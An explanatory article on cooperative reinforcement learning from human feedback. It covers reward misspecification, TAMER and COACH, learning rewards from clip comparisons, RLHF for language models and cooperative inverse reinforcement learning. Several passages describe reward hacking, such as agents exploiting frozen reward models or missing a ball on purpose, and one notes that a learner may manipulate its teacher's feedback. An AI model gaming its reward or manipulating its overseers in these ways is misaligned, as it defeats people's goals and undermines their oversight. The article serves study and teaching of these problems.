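# Cooperative reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people kept in charge

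## What makes reinforcement learning cooperative

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance. In cooperative reinforcement learning, the program does not fully know its goal, and a person helps it learn the goal by demonstrating what to do, scoring or comparing its attempts, or correcting it. The person and the program count as partners because the success of both is measured against the person's goal.

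### States, actions, reward and policy

Suppose a household robot tidies a living room. The room's *state* at any moment includes where the robot stands, where the toys lie and whether the vase on the low table is upright. The robot has a set of *actions*, such as rolling forward, turning, gripping and letting go. Each action leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance because a toy can slip out of the gripper. The *reward function* scores what the robot does, and training aims to maximize the total score. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The buyer gets a robot that runs the policy and usually no longer uses the reward function.

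A Markov decision process (MDP) joins these pieces. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give the standard definition, a list of five items ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the room moves to state s′ when the robot takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.
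- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives each action a probability in each state. The best policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The robot knows neither T nor R at first and has to learn about them by acting.

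Nothing in the definition settles where R comes from.

### What a hand-written reward leaves out

Suppose the programmer gives the robot one point for each toy that lands in the toy box and deducts 0.01 for each second spent. One toy lies beyond the low table. The straight route knocks over the vase, takes 10 seconds and scores 0.90. The detour around the vase takes 14 seconds and scores 0.86. Because the straight route scores higher, training that works correctly will produce a robot that breaks vases.

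The example adapts one from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where a robot has to carry a box across a room. They point out that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else, so the agent may accept a major disruption in exchange for a tiny gain (here, four hundredths of a point). The programmer can deduct a point for the vase, but would then have to do the same for the lamp, the charging cable and the half-finished jigsaw on the carpet. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such thing. They treat *reward hacking* as a separate problem, in which the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

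Even the part of a task that people want done can be hard to specify as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to build a suitable one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the reward includes only some. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if any of an omitted attribute were left, the robot could still trade a little of it for a little more of an included one, so it would not have finished optimising.

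Consider a content feed with four attributes that a person values: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. A reward that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. As the system optimizes this reward, the person's utility first rises and then falls, so early results can make the reward look better than it is.

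A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the person's utility must be unable to stay above any fixed level as some attribute goes to positive or negative infinity, and the minimum value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. The second condition matters for the living room because a vase can break only once, so the theorem's "arbitrarily low" utility does not follow from broken vases. The theorem is more relevant where the omitted attribute can keep getting worse.

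Evidence from actual reward functions also supports the theory. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions that specialists had designed for earlier research on self-driving cars, and found near-universal flaws.

Having a language model design the reward has not removed the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. In a simulated care task, one resulting policy for scratching a patient's itch scored at least 75% on the simulator's own reference reward. At one point it also pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate score built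 to reflect human preferences. The reference rewards for walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid were also unreliable. Of 67 learned policies, 9 passed 75%, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but some evidence doesn't depend on their ratings. The experimenters also scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward.

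A better reward would not prevent every domestic accident, though. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) recounts press reports of a robot vacuum in Florida that smeared animal faeces around a house, and of another in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. The paper attributes such cases to the machine's incomplete knowledge of its surroundings, which can cause harm even when the machine's objective matches what the user wants.

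### Three requirements

The cooperative alternative bundles together three requirements that are easier to judge apart.

**The system learns its goal from people.** *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the human in the loop defines the objective and refines it step by step, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes it ahead of time. The owner of the tidying robot doesn't need to think of the vase in advance, but she does need to notice when it falls or nearly falls, and have some way to tell the robot that this was bad.

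**The learning continues.** Households change. Once a baby starts to crawl, a marble under the sofa is a hazard, but a goal the robot learned the year before gives marbles no special weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this requirement some theoretical support. If the person regularly replaces the incomplete reward in response to the current state, the robot can produce value for her even under adversarial assumptions about its behavior between updates. To choose each new reward, she has to be able to see what the robot has been depleting.

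**People keep the power to correct the system.** *Retained oversight* means that people can inspect, correct, retrain or stop the system, and that they keep this ability over time. It is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machine and off-switch, and it depends partly on *corrigibility*, the system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resistance.

A system can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. An ordinary robot vacuum with a fixed program and a power button leaves its owner in charge but learns nothing about what she wants. A robot that spends a month learning her preferences and then ships with its policy frozen has a learned goal that will slowly go out of date. A robot that learns from her every day, but that she cannot stop while it is running, meets the first two requirements and fails the last.

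The requirements can also conflict. A machine that keeps learning from feedback may do better by manipulating its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise than by changing its own behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues list this incentive among the disputed weaknesses of the approach. So a machine that keeps learning still needs an off-switch, and on some views continued learning makes one more necessary.

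### Two meanings of the name

"Cooperative reinforcement learning" more often means several machines learning to work as a team. In a typical case, two tidying robots share one reward and learn to divide the rooms between them. Any people present are not part of the learning problem.

Chan's (2017) senior thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term for cooperation between a person and a machine. It extends an earlier framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot share one reward function and only the person knows it. Chan drops the assumption that the person knows it at the outset. In his simplest example, a robot can make tea or coffee before its owner wakes, and she has yet to find out which she prefers. Her preference never changes once she finds it, and the thesis does not deal with shutdown, so even the thesis with this name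 covers only part of the three requirements.

Christiano and colleagues also made the link in the same year, writing that their method "could also be seen" as a specific instance of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences. They made this remark in their section on related work, and their algorithm does not depend on it.

### Demonstrations, TAMER and COACH

The oldest way to learn a person's goal is to watch her. In imitation learning, the robot copies what she does. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it infers a reward function that would explain her behaviour, then trains on that function. Both methods need someone who can do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations are generally consistent with more than one reward function, that the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a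 machine to do. For example, someone tidying in a hurry may throw toys at the box from across the room but not want a robot to do the same.

Judging is easier than doing, or so Knox and Stone (2008) assumed in *TAMER*, a framework whose name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". They took the reward function out of the MDP and put a human trainer in its place, who watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals. The agent fits a model that predicts those signals and picks whichever action it predicts will please the trainer most right now. It does not add up future rewards, because the trainer has presumably already thought about consequences. (For this reason Knox and Stone said their algorithm was not reinforcement learning in the textbook sense.)

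Human feedback helped a TAMER agent learn the video game Tetris faster at the start. By its third game, the agent was clearing about 66 lines, while the best rival in the comparison cleared 5. But it peaked there, and one of the methods without human feedback eventually reached more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. In a test of *Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version with neural networks, nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes at a bowling game. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average over two games.

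TAMER assumes that people give an action the same feedback however the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with paid online participants, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, and found that feedback depended on the dog's earlier behavior. Participants had previously watched a bad, mediocre or good dog. In the last round, all the dogs behaved in the same mediocre way. On a scale from −50 to 50, the dog's first step received an average of +9.8 from people used to the bad dog, −18.3 from those used to the mediocre one and −10.8 from those used to the good one.

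Their algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), builds this in. It reads feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the total reward to expect from state s under the current policy, and Q^π(s, a) is the total if the robot first takes action a and then carries on as usual. Say that dragging a toy across the floor is worth 2, lifting it with one gripper 5 and lifting it with two grippers 8. For a robot that nearly always drags, the one-gripper lift has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. For a robot that nearly always uses both, the same lift comes out at about −3. Once the robot reliably does the best thing, the advantage of doing it again is close to zero, which fits the observation that trainers gradually stop praising. COACH feeds the trainer's signal f straight into the policy: it changes the policy's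 parameters θ in proportion to f · ∇_θ log π(a | s), so praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less so.

With COACH, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The same robot tended to forget what it had learned when trained with TAMER. After a burst of strong rewards for staying still, a single weaker reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off. The trainer was a co-author, so the demonstration shows that COACH can work for an expert, but it is little evidence of how well it would work for ordinary owners. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues later extended COACH to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), and taught an agent tasks in the game Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. However, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop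 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for, and proved convergence only for a modified version.

(There is a second, unrelated COACH, "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans", which Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) combined with neural networks in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. There the trainer corrects the robot's actions as it performs them.)

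TAMER and the first COACH both take the goal from a person, but they differ in what happens when that person stops giving feedback. A TAMER agent can keep learning from its model of the person's signals, whereas a COACH agent keeps its policy but learns nothing more until the person returns. This dependence on a person's presence was the obstacle for Christiano and colleagues, because Atari games took thousands of hours of play to learn, too much for people to score in full. They kept TAMER's idea of a learned reward and asked people only to compare short clips, which covered less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

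## Learning a reward from human comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a system that fits a reward model to a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons of short clips of an agent's behavior. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to score well on the reward model. The person comparing the clips never has to give the agent's performance a numerical score.

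Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to *preference-based reinforcement learning*, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. In some early systems, people compared whole runs of behaviour on small problems where researchers could describe the goal with hand-picked features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and cut the runs into clips of 1 to 2 seconds. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

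### Three processes at once

The system has two neural networks, the policy π and the reward model r̂, which takes an observation and an action and returns a number, the predicted reward for that step. Three processes update the two networks:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that r̂ predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a rater, who compares them.
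3. The system refits r̂ to the comparisons it has collected.

The three processes run asynchronously. The agent's clips go to the rater, the rater's comparisons are used to update the reward model r̂, and the updated model goes back to the agent. If the rater takes a break, the agent keeps training on the latest r̂.

Because the reward model is revised during training, Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly and had already worked with changing rewards. For the simulated robots, they also tuned a bonus for varied behaviour, because an agent that keeps repeating the same behaviour may never try the actions that a revised reward model scores highly.

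The rater saw the two clips side by side and answered left, right, tie or can't tell. A tie counted half for each clip, and the system discarded any pair marked "can't tell". The instructions asked raters to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. Raters were not supposed to favor an agent for having more lives left or having reached a later level, because two clips almost never start from the same situation. Raters on the Atari games first played the game for five minutes and got a line or two of guidance. For the tennis-like game Pong, the guidance was to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and not let it past your own.

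Raters make comparisons frequently at first, then less often. On Atari, they judged 500 pairs from an untrained policy before training began. After T million frames, the rate was roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), so it had halved by 5 million frames and fallen to a sixth of its initial value by 25 million. Early comparisons matter because a poor reward model at the start can teach the policy something it never unlearns, but raters also need time to judge situations that only a better policy reaches. The Atari system kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight.

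### From a choice to a number

A rater judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward for each step. The link between them is a human model, an assumption about how a person's goals produce her judgements. Write Σr̂(σ) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of clip σ. The assumed probability that the rater prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σr̂(σ¹)) / (exp(Σr̂(σ¹)) + exp(Σr̂(σ²))).

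This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Here the gap between two clips' total rewards predicts how often a rater picks one over the other. When the totals are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either clip, and when the gap is large, the rater is nearly certain to pick the one with the higher total.

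The tidying robot's behaviour can be split into clips of 25 steps, the length used on Atari. In one clip, the robot goes around the low table, and its reward under r̂ averages 0.08 a step, for a total of 2. In the other, it cuts the corner and brushes the vase, and its reward averages 0.04 a step, for a total of 1. The predicted probability that the owner prefers the first clip is e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.389/10.107, or 0.731.

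Christiano and colleagues then allow for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives the adjusted probability as 0.9P̂ + 0.05. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

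loss(r̂) = −Σ ( μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹] ),

where the sum runs over all comparisons and μ records the answer: (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. If the owner picks the careful clip, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.708, about 0.345. If she picks the other, it is −ln 0.292, about 1.231, and a tie gives the average of the two, about 0.788. Fitting changes the parameters of r̂ to bring the total loss down. After the expected answer, that means raising the predicted rewards in the careful clip a little and lowering those in the careless one.

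The owner never says which of the 25 steps decided her choice, so the network has to infer this from other comparisons, such as ones where the robot cuts the same corner with no vase on the table. The same network scores every step, so what it learns from one clip also affects how it scores similar-looking steps. This lets it use a few thousand answers to produce rewards for tens of millions of steps.

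The 10% correction matters most when a rater hits the wrong key on an obvious pair. Suppose the totals are 10 and 0, and the rater picks the clip with 0. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10, and the answer pulls on r̂ about twice as hard as one about two equal clips. With the correction, the loss is about 3 and the pull almost vanishes. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however clear the case. Answering at random 10% of the time means being wrong on 5% of obvious pairs. Ibarz and colleagues later found mistake rates between 5% and 10% among their own raters, so the assumed rate was, if anything, slightly low.

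Some properties of a reward don't show up in comparisons. If r̂ gave every step an extra 3 points, the difference between two clips of equal length would stay the same. The system therefore shifts the predictions to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread before the policy trains on them. The relative size of rewards is a harder problem. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 produces the same answer as comparing 10 with 100, and that the reward model can learn the difference only if the comparisons happen to include pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards. They give this as one of two reasons why their agents in the submarine game Seaquest never learned to surface, because the comparisons did not show how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers up than for shooting enemies.

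### Choosing which clips to show

A rater's time is the scarce resource, so it seems sensible to spend it on the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models where one would do. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some appear twice and others not at all. The average of the three, after rescaling, served as r̂. (For each model they also held back about 37% of the data, to check that it wasn't merely memorising answers.)

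The system also used the three models to choose which pairs to show the rater. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the rater's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models put the first clip's chance of winning at 90%, 50% and 15%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the rater's answer can help correct it. The answer will probably add little if the predictions are 72%, 73% and 75%.

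Choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagreed did worse on some tasks than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it was no better than random choice on Atari and running several reward models slowed down the updates. Christiano and colleagues had called it a crude approximation from the start. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer, but that is much harder to calculate. Disagreement is a poor stand-in for that value if, for instance, the three models disagree about a clip because it is confusing, since the rater may not be able to judge it any better.

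### Simulated robots

The first experiments tested whether comparisons could replace an existing reward function. They used eight tasks in a physics simulator, including a one-legged hopper, a swimmer, an "ant" and an arm that has to reach a dot. Each task had a built-in reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to grade it afterwards.

In the standard versions, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn a good deal about the task from that without human feedback. The experimenters replaced those endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also removed the penalty for large motor forces from the built-in rewards, because a rater can't see forces in a video.

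For each task, one agent learned from 700 human comparisons. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher built-in reward. Others trained directly on the built-in reward. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to direct training on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

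With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the built-in reward. This is odd because the program that made the comparisons used only that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the agent gets feedback sooner. The conference version of the paper adds small changes in the scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied behaviour as possible explanations.

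Human comparisons clearly beat synthetic ones on the ant task. The researchers instructed raters to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and second at whether it was moving to the right. This order proved useful because the robot has to stay upright before it can run. The built-in reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Some of the credit belongs to the researchers, since the raters were following their priorities.

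The statistical evidence from human raters is thin because each human curve is a single run, while each curve for synthetic comparisons or built-in reward averages five. An author did the rating for two of the eight tasks because time was short, and one rater on the hopper task departed from the usual schedule, which made progress uneven. Small gaps between the human and synthetic curves could easily be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one on the ant task is worth taking seriously.

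### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. The experimenters blacked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. The results with human raters again came from a single run, while all other results were averages of three runs.

Synthetic comparisons show how well the method could work with a rater who never makes mistakes. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game's score. On Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, they often reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

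Comparisons from human raters worked about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected this was because raters made mistakes, different raters on the same run were inconsistent with each other, and raters worked at an uneven pace, which bunched their answers around a few stages of the agent's progress.

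The clearest failure was Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in a blog post, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper's assessment of Breakout is less harsh.

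Human comparisons beat training on the true score in Enduro, a driving game that awards points for overtaking. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes, so the experiments' algorithm had almost nothing to learn from when trained on the score. Raters gave it something to learn from by rewarding any progress towards the car in front. But another algorithm, deep Q-learning (DQN), does about equally well when trained on the game's score with no human help. In their follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues used an algorithm related to DQN and scored 1,600 on Enduro with synthetic comparisons alone, where the 2017 set-up had scored 0. So the raters were making up for the original algorithm's poor exploration on Enduro, which a better algorithm could also overcome.

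Human feedback hurt performance about as readily as it helped. When Ibarz and colleagues compared human raters with synthetic comparisons on nine games, human feedback did better only on BeamRider and clearly worse on three games. In Pong and Breakout, raters valued hitting the ball over scoring points, and the reward model learned the same preference. Missing the ball on purpose then sometimes increased the reward, because the restart gave an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters punished deaths, which the game's own score does not, and the agent learned to hardly move. These were also single runs, but they suggest that human feedback helped on the ant and in Enduro because the raters' idea of progress happened to suit the task, not because human judgement is better in general.

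Learning from comparisons also has a limit that better raters would not remove. Raters can only choose between things the agent does, so if it never reaches anything worth preferring, they have no basis for choosing. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, another exploration game, for this reason. Ibarz and colleagues got around the problem by starting the agent off with recordings of an expert player. These demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Adding comparisons helped too. With only about 1,000 of them, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, the demonstrations made the results worse.

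### The backflip, and what it cost

Games and benchmark robot tasks already have reward functions, so they don't need human raters. Christiano and colleagues therefore also taught three behaviours that had no reward function. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars rather than pass them, though changes in the background scenery confused it.

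According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, the hopper got through about 70 hours of simulated practice while the rater put in that one hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied a term for rolling backwards by a factor that included the robot's height and two other quantities. The resulting flip worked but looked, in their words, "a lot less elegant". The researchers were themselves the raters for all three behaviours, and they also judged the results by eye. The backflip therefore shows that people who know what they are looking for can teach a behaviour faster than they can program it, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary robot owners.

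The central claim of the 2017 paper was about cost. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computer time to train one Atari agent cost about $25. Once human labor costs about as much as computing, asking people fewer questions saves little. An Atari run used 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million training steps. That is 0.55%, which fits the claim of "less than 1%". The figure of 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version, which Leike and colleagues repeat, is too low for these runs.

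### Taking the system apart

To see which parts mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. They did this with synthetic comparisons only, 700 on each robot task and about 5,500 on each Atari game, so the results concern the algorithm and leave human raters out of it. There were six variants:

- choosing pairs at random, with the three reward models kept;
- using one reward model instead of three, which also meant choosing at random;
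- collecting every comparison at the beginning of training;
- dropping one of the two safeguards against memorising the answers;
- on the robots, comparing single frames instead of clips;
- giving the reward model the true total for each clip instead of a comparison.

Single frames worked much worse than clips, and the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from them. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. Raters also needed a moment to understand any scene before they could judge it. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which this initial delay no longer dominated and viewing time grew with length.

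Replacing comparisons with true totals gave much worse results on the robot tasks, even though a number contains more information than a choice. Rewards on those tasks vary widely in size, which makes exact values hard for a network to predict, whereas a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, where the standard set-up reduces every reward to roughly its sign, the two methods gave different results but neither was consistently better. The main reason for using comparisons was that people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about a score.

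The third change, taking all the comparisons from the start of training, was the most instructive. The agents often did badly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

### Why a changing policy outruns a fixed reward model

Early comparisons in Pong all show a beginner. The agent mostly misses the ball, so the raters (here a program) mostly teach the reward model r̂ that missing is bad and returning the ball is good, which is an accurate guide for a beginner. A few million steps later, the agent returns every ball and now needs to get one past the opponent. The early clips contain little information about that, so r̂ has to extrapolate. According to Leike and colleagues, r̂ can overestimate the reward in situations on which it has had no feedback, and training then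 pushes the agent towards those situations.

The guesses could be right on average and still lead the policy to a worse behaviour. Suppose there are a hundred behaviours that no rater has seen, each truly worth 1 per clip, and that r̂ is off by up to 2 in either direction but its predictions still average 1. The policy moves towards whichever behaviour r̂ scores highest, at nearly 3, rather than sampling all hundred evenly. It stays there even when a familiar behaviour is truly worth 2. More optimisation makes the policy more likely to find the behaviour that r̂ overestimates most.

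Online feedback, collected on the current policy's behaviour during training, corrects the reward model's errors about behaviour the policy tries. When the policy drifts into behaviour that r̂ overrates, clips of it appear in the comparison pairs, raters mark it down, and r̂ falls to a sensible value for that behaviour. Errors about behaviour the policy never tries can remain in the reward model without doing harm.

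In a stricter test, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs, in which comparisons had come in throughout, and used them to train new agents from scratch. No game went significantly better, even though a finished reward model should guide training better than one still being updated. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and the exploration game Hero, the new agents did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their actual score collapsed. Each new agent had played differently from the first and found loopholes that the first agent never reached, or that raters had not yet had reason to close. When feedback continued during training, scores sometimes dipped while predicted reward rose, but the reward hacking didn't last.

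On this evidence, a reward model is trustworthy only near the behaviour that people have recently judged, and a policy keeps moving away from that behaviour as it trains. The continuous loop therefore helps keep the reward model reliable, as well as saving on labelling. The evidence comes from games, mostly with synthetic comparisons, and it depends on the rater being able to tell that the new behaviour is bad.

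### The move to language models

Within three years, researchers had adapted the method to language models and dropped several of its parts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had raters pick the best of four pieces of text, fitted a single reward model, and added a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the original language model. At first they kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. On summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the resulting policy 64% of the time to one trained on the same number of labels collected only from the original model's output (the paper's introduction gives 71%), though continued collection made no difference on simpler matters of style. Ziegler and colleagues still abandoned it because the interleaved processes were hard to debug,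 a bug in any one of them broke the whole run, and by the time they spotted a careless rater, that rater's answers might already have shaped the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved entirely to large batches, in which raters compare summaries, the researchers refit the reward model, and the policy then trains against it with no new feedback until the next batch. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula but left out the assumption that 10% of answers are random, and their reward model scores a whole summary instead of each step. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitating such summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to models that follow written instructions in 2022. By then it was called reinforcement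 learning from human feedback, a name often credited to the 2017 paper, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that the paper did not use it.

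## Human and machine as players with one shared goal

A rater in RLHF judges clips from outside the home, while a robot's owner also picks up toys herself, points at the vase, answers questions and sometimes waits. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which the robot can learn about her goal from all of this behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out CIRL, the version that most later work builds on.

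Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has two faults. A robot that watches its owner every morning can correctly infer that she wants coffee, but if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing her reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person behaves as if no robot were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. To teach the robot well, the owner would also show it where the spare packet is and what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

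### The rules of the game

The definition extends the MDP to two players, the human H and the robot R:

- S is the set of states, as before, and γ the discount factor.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability of the next state, given what both of them do.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in it stands for one complete goal, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward under that goal.
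- P₀ is the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.

A starting state and a reward parameter θ are drawn at random, and θ stays fixed for the whole game. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so the robot never observes the reward.

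A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. Economists have studied a related problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee with his own desires. In this game the machine has no desires of its own, and all the difficulty comes from one player knowing something the other doesn't.

### Teaching, asking and waiting

Teaching and learning can both increase the reward even though the reward function contains no bonus for either, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with an example about office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

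Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her own work is then worth 0.02 less, and the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

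One of each brings a total of 1 + 50 = 51, while two paperclips bring 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The expert would do so only at θ = 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. The example therefore proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not that they lower the total by much.

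The difference was clearer in a simulated navigation task, where a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find its own way from a random square. An expert drove straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. An instructive demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. Both demonstrators were programs, so the test addresses how people should demonstrate a task, not how they actually do it.

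Asking is the robot's counterpart to teaching. Suppose it finds the half-finished jigsaw on the carpet and puts the probability that the owner has given up on it at p. Clearing it away is worth 1 if she has and −3 if she hasn't, which gives 4p − 3 on average. Leaving it is worth 0. Asking her costs 0.2 of annoyance and guarantees the right choice, so it is worth p − 0.2. Asking is best whenever p is between 0.2 and about 0.93. Outside that range the robot is sure enough to act without bothering her. (The off-switch game applies similar reasoning to shutdown.)

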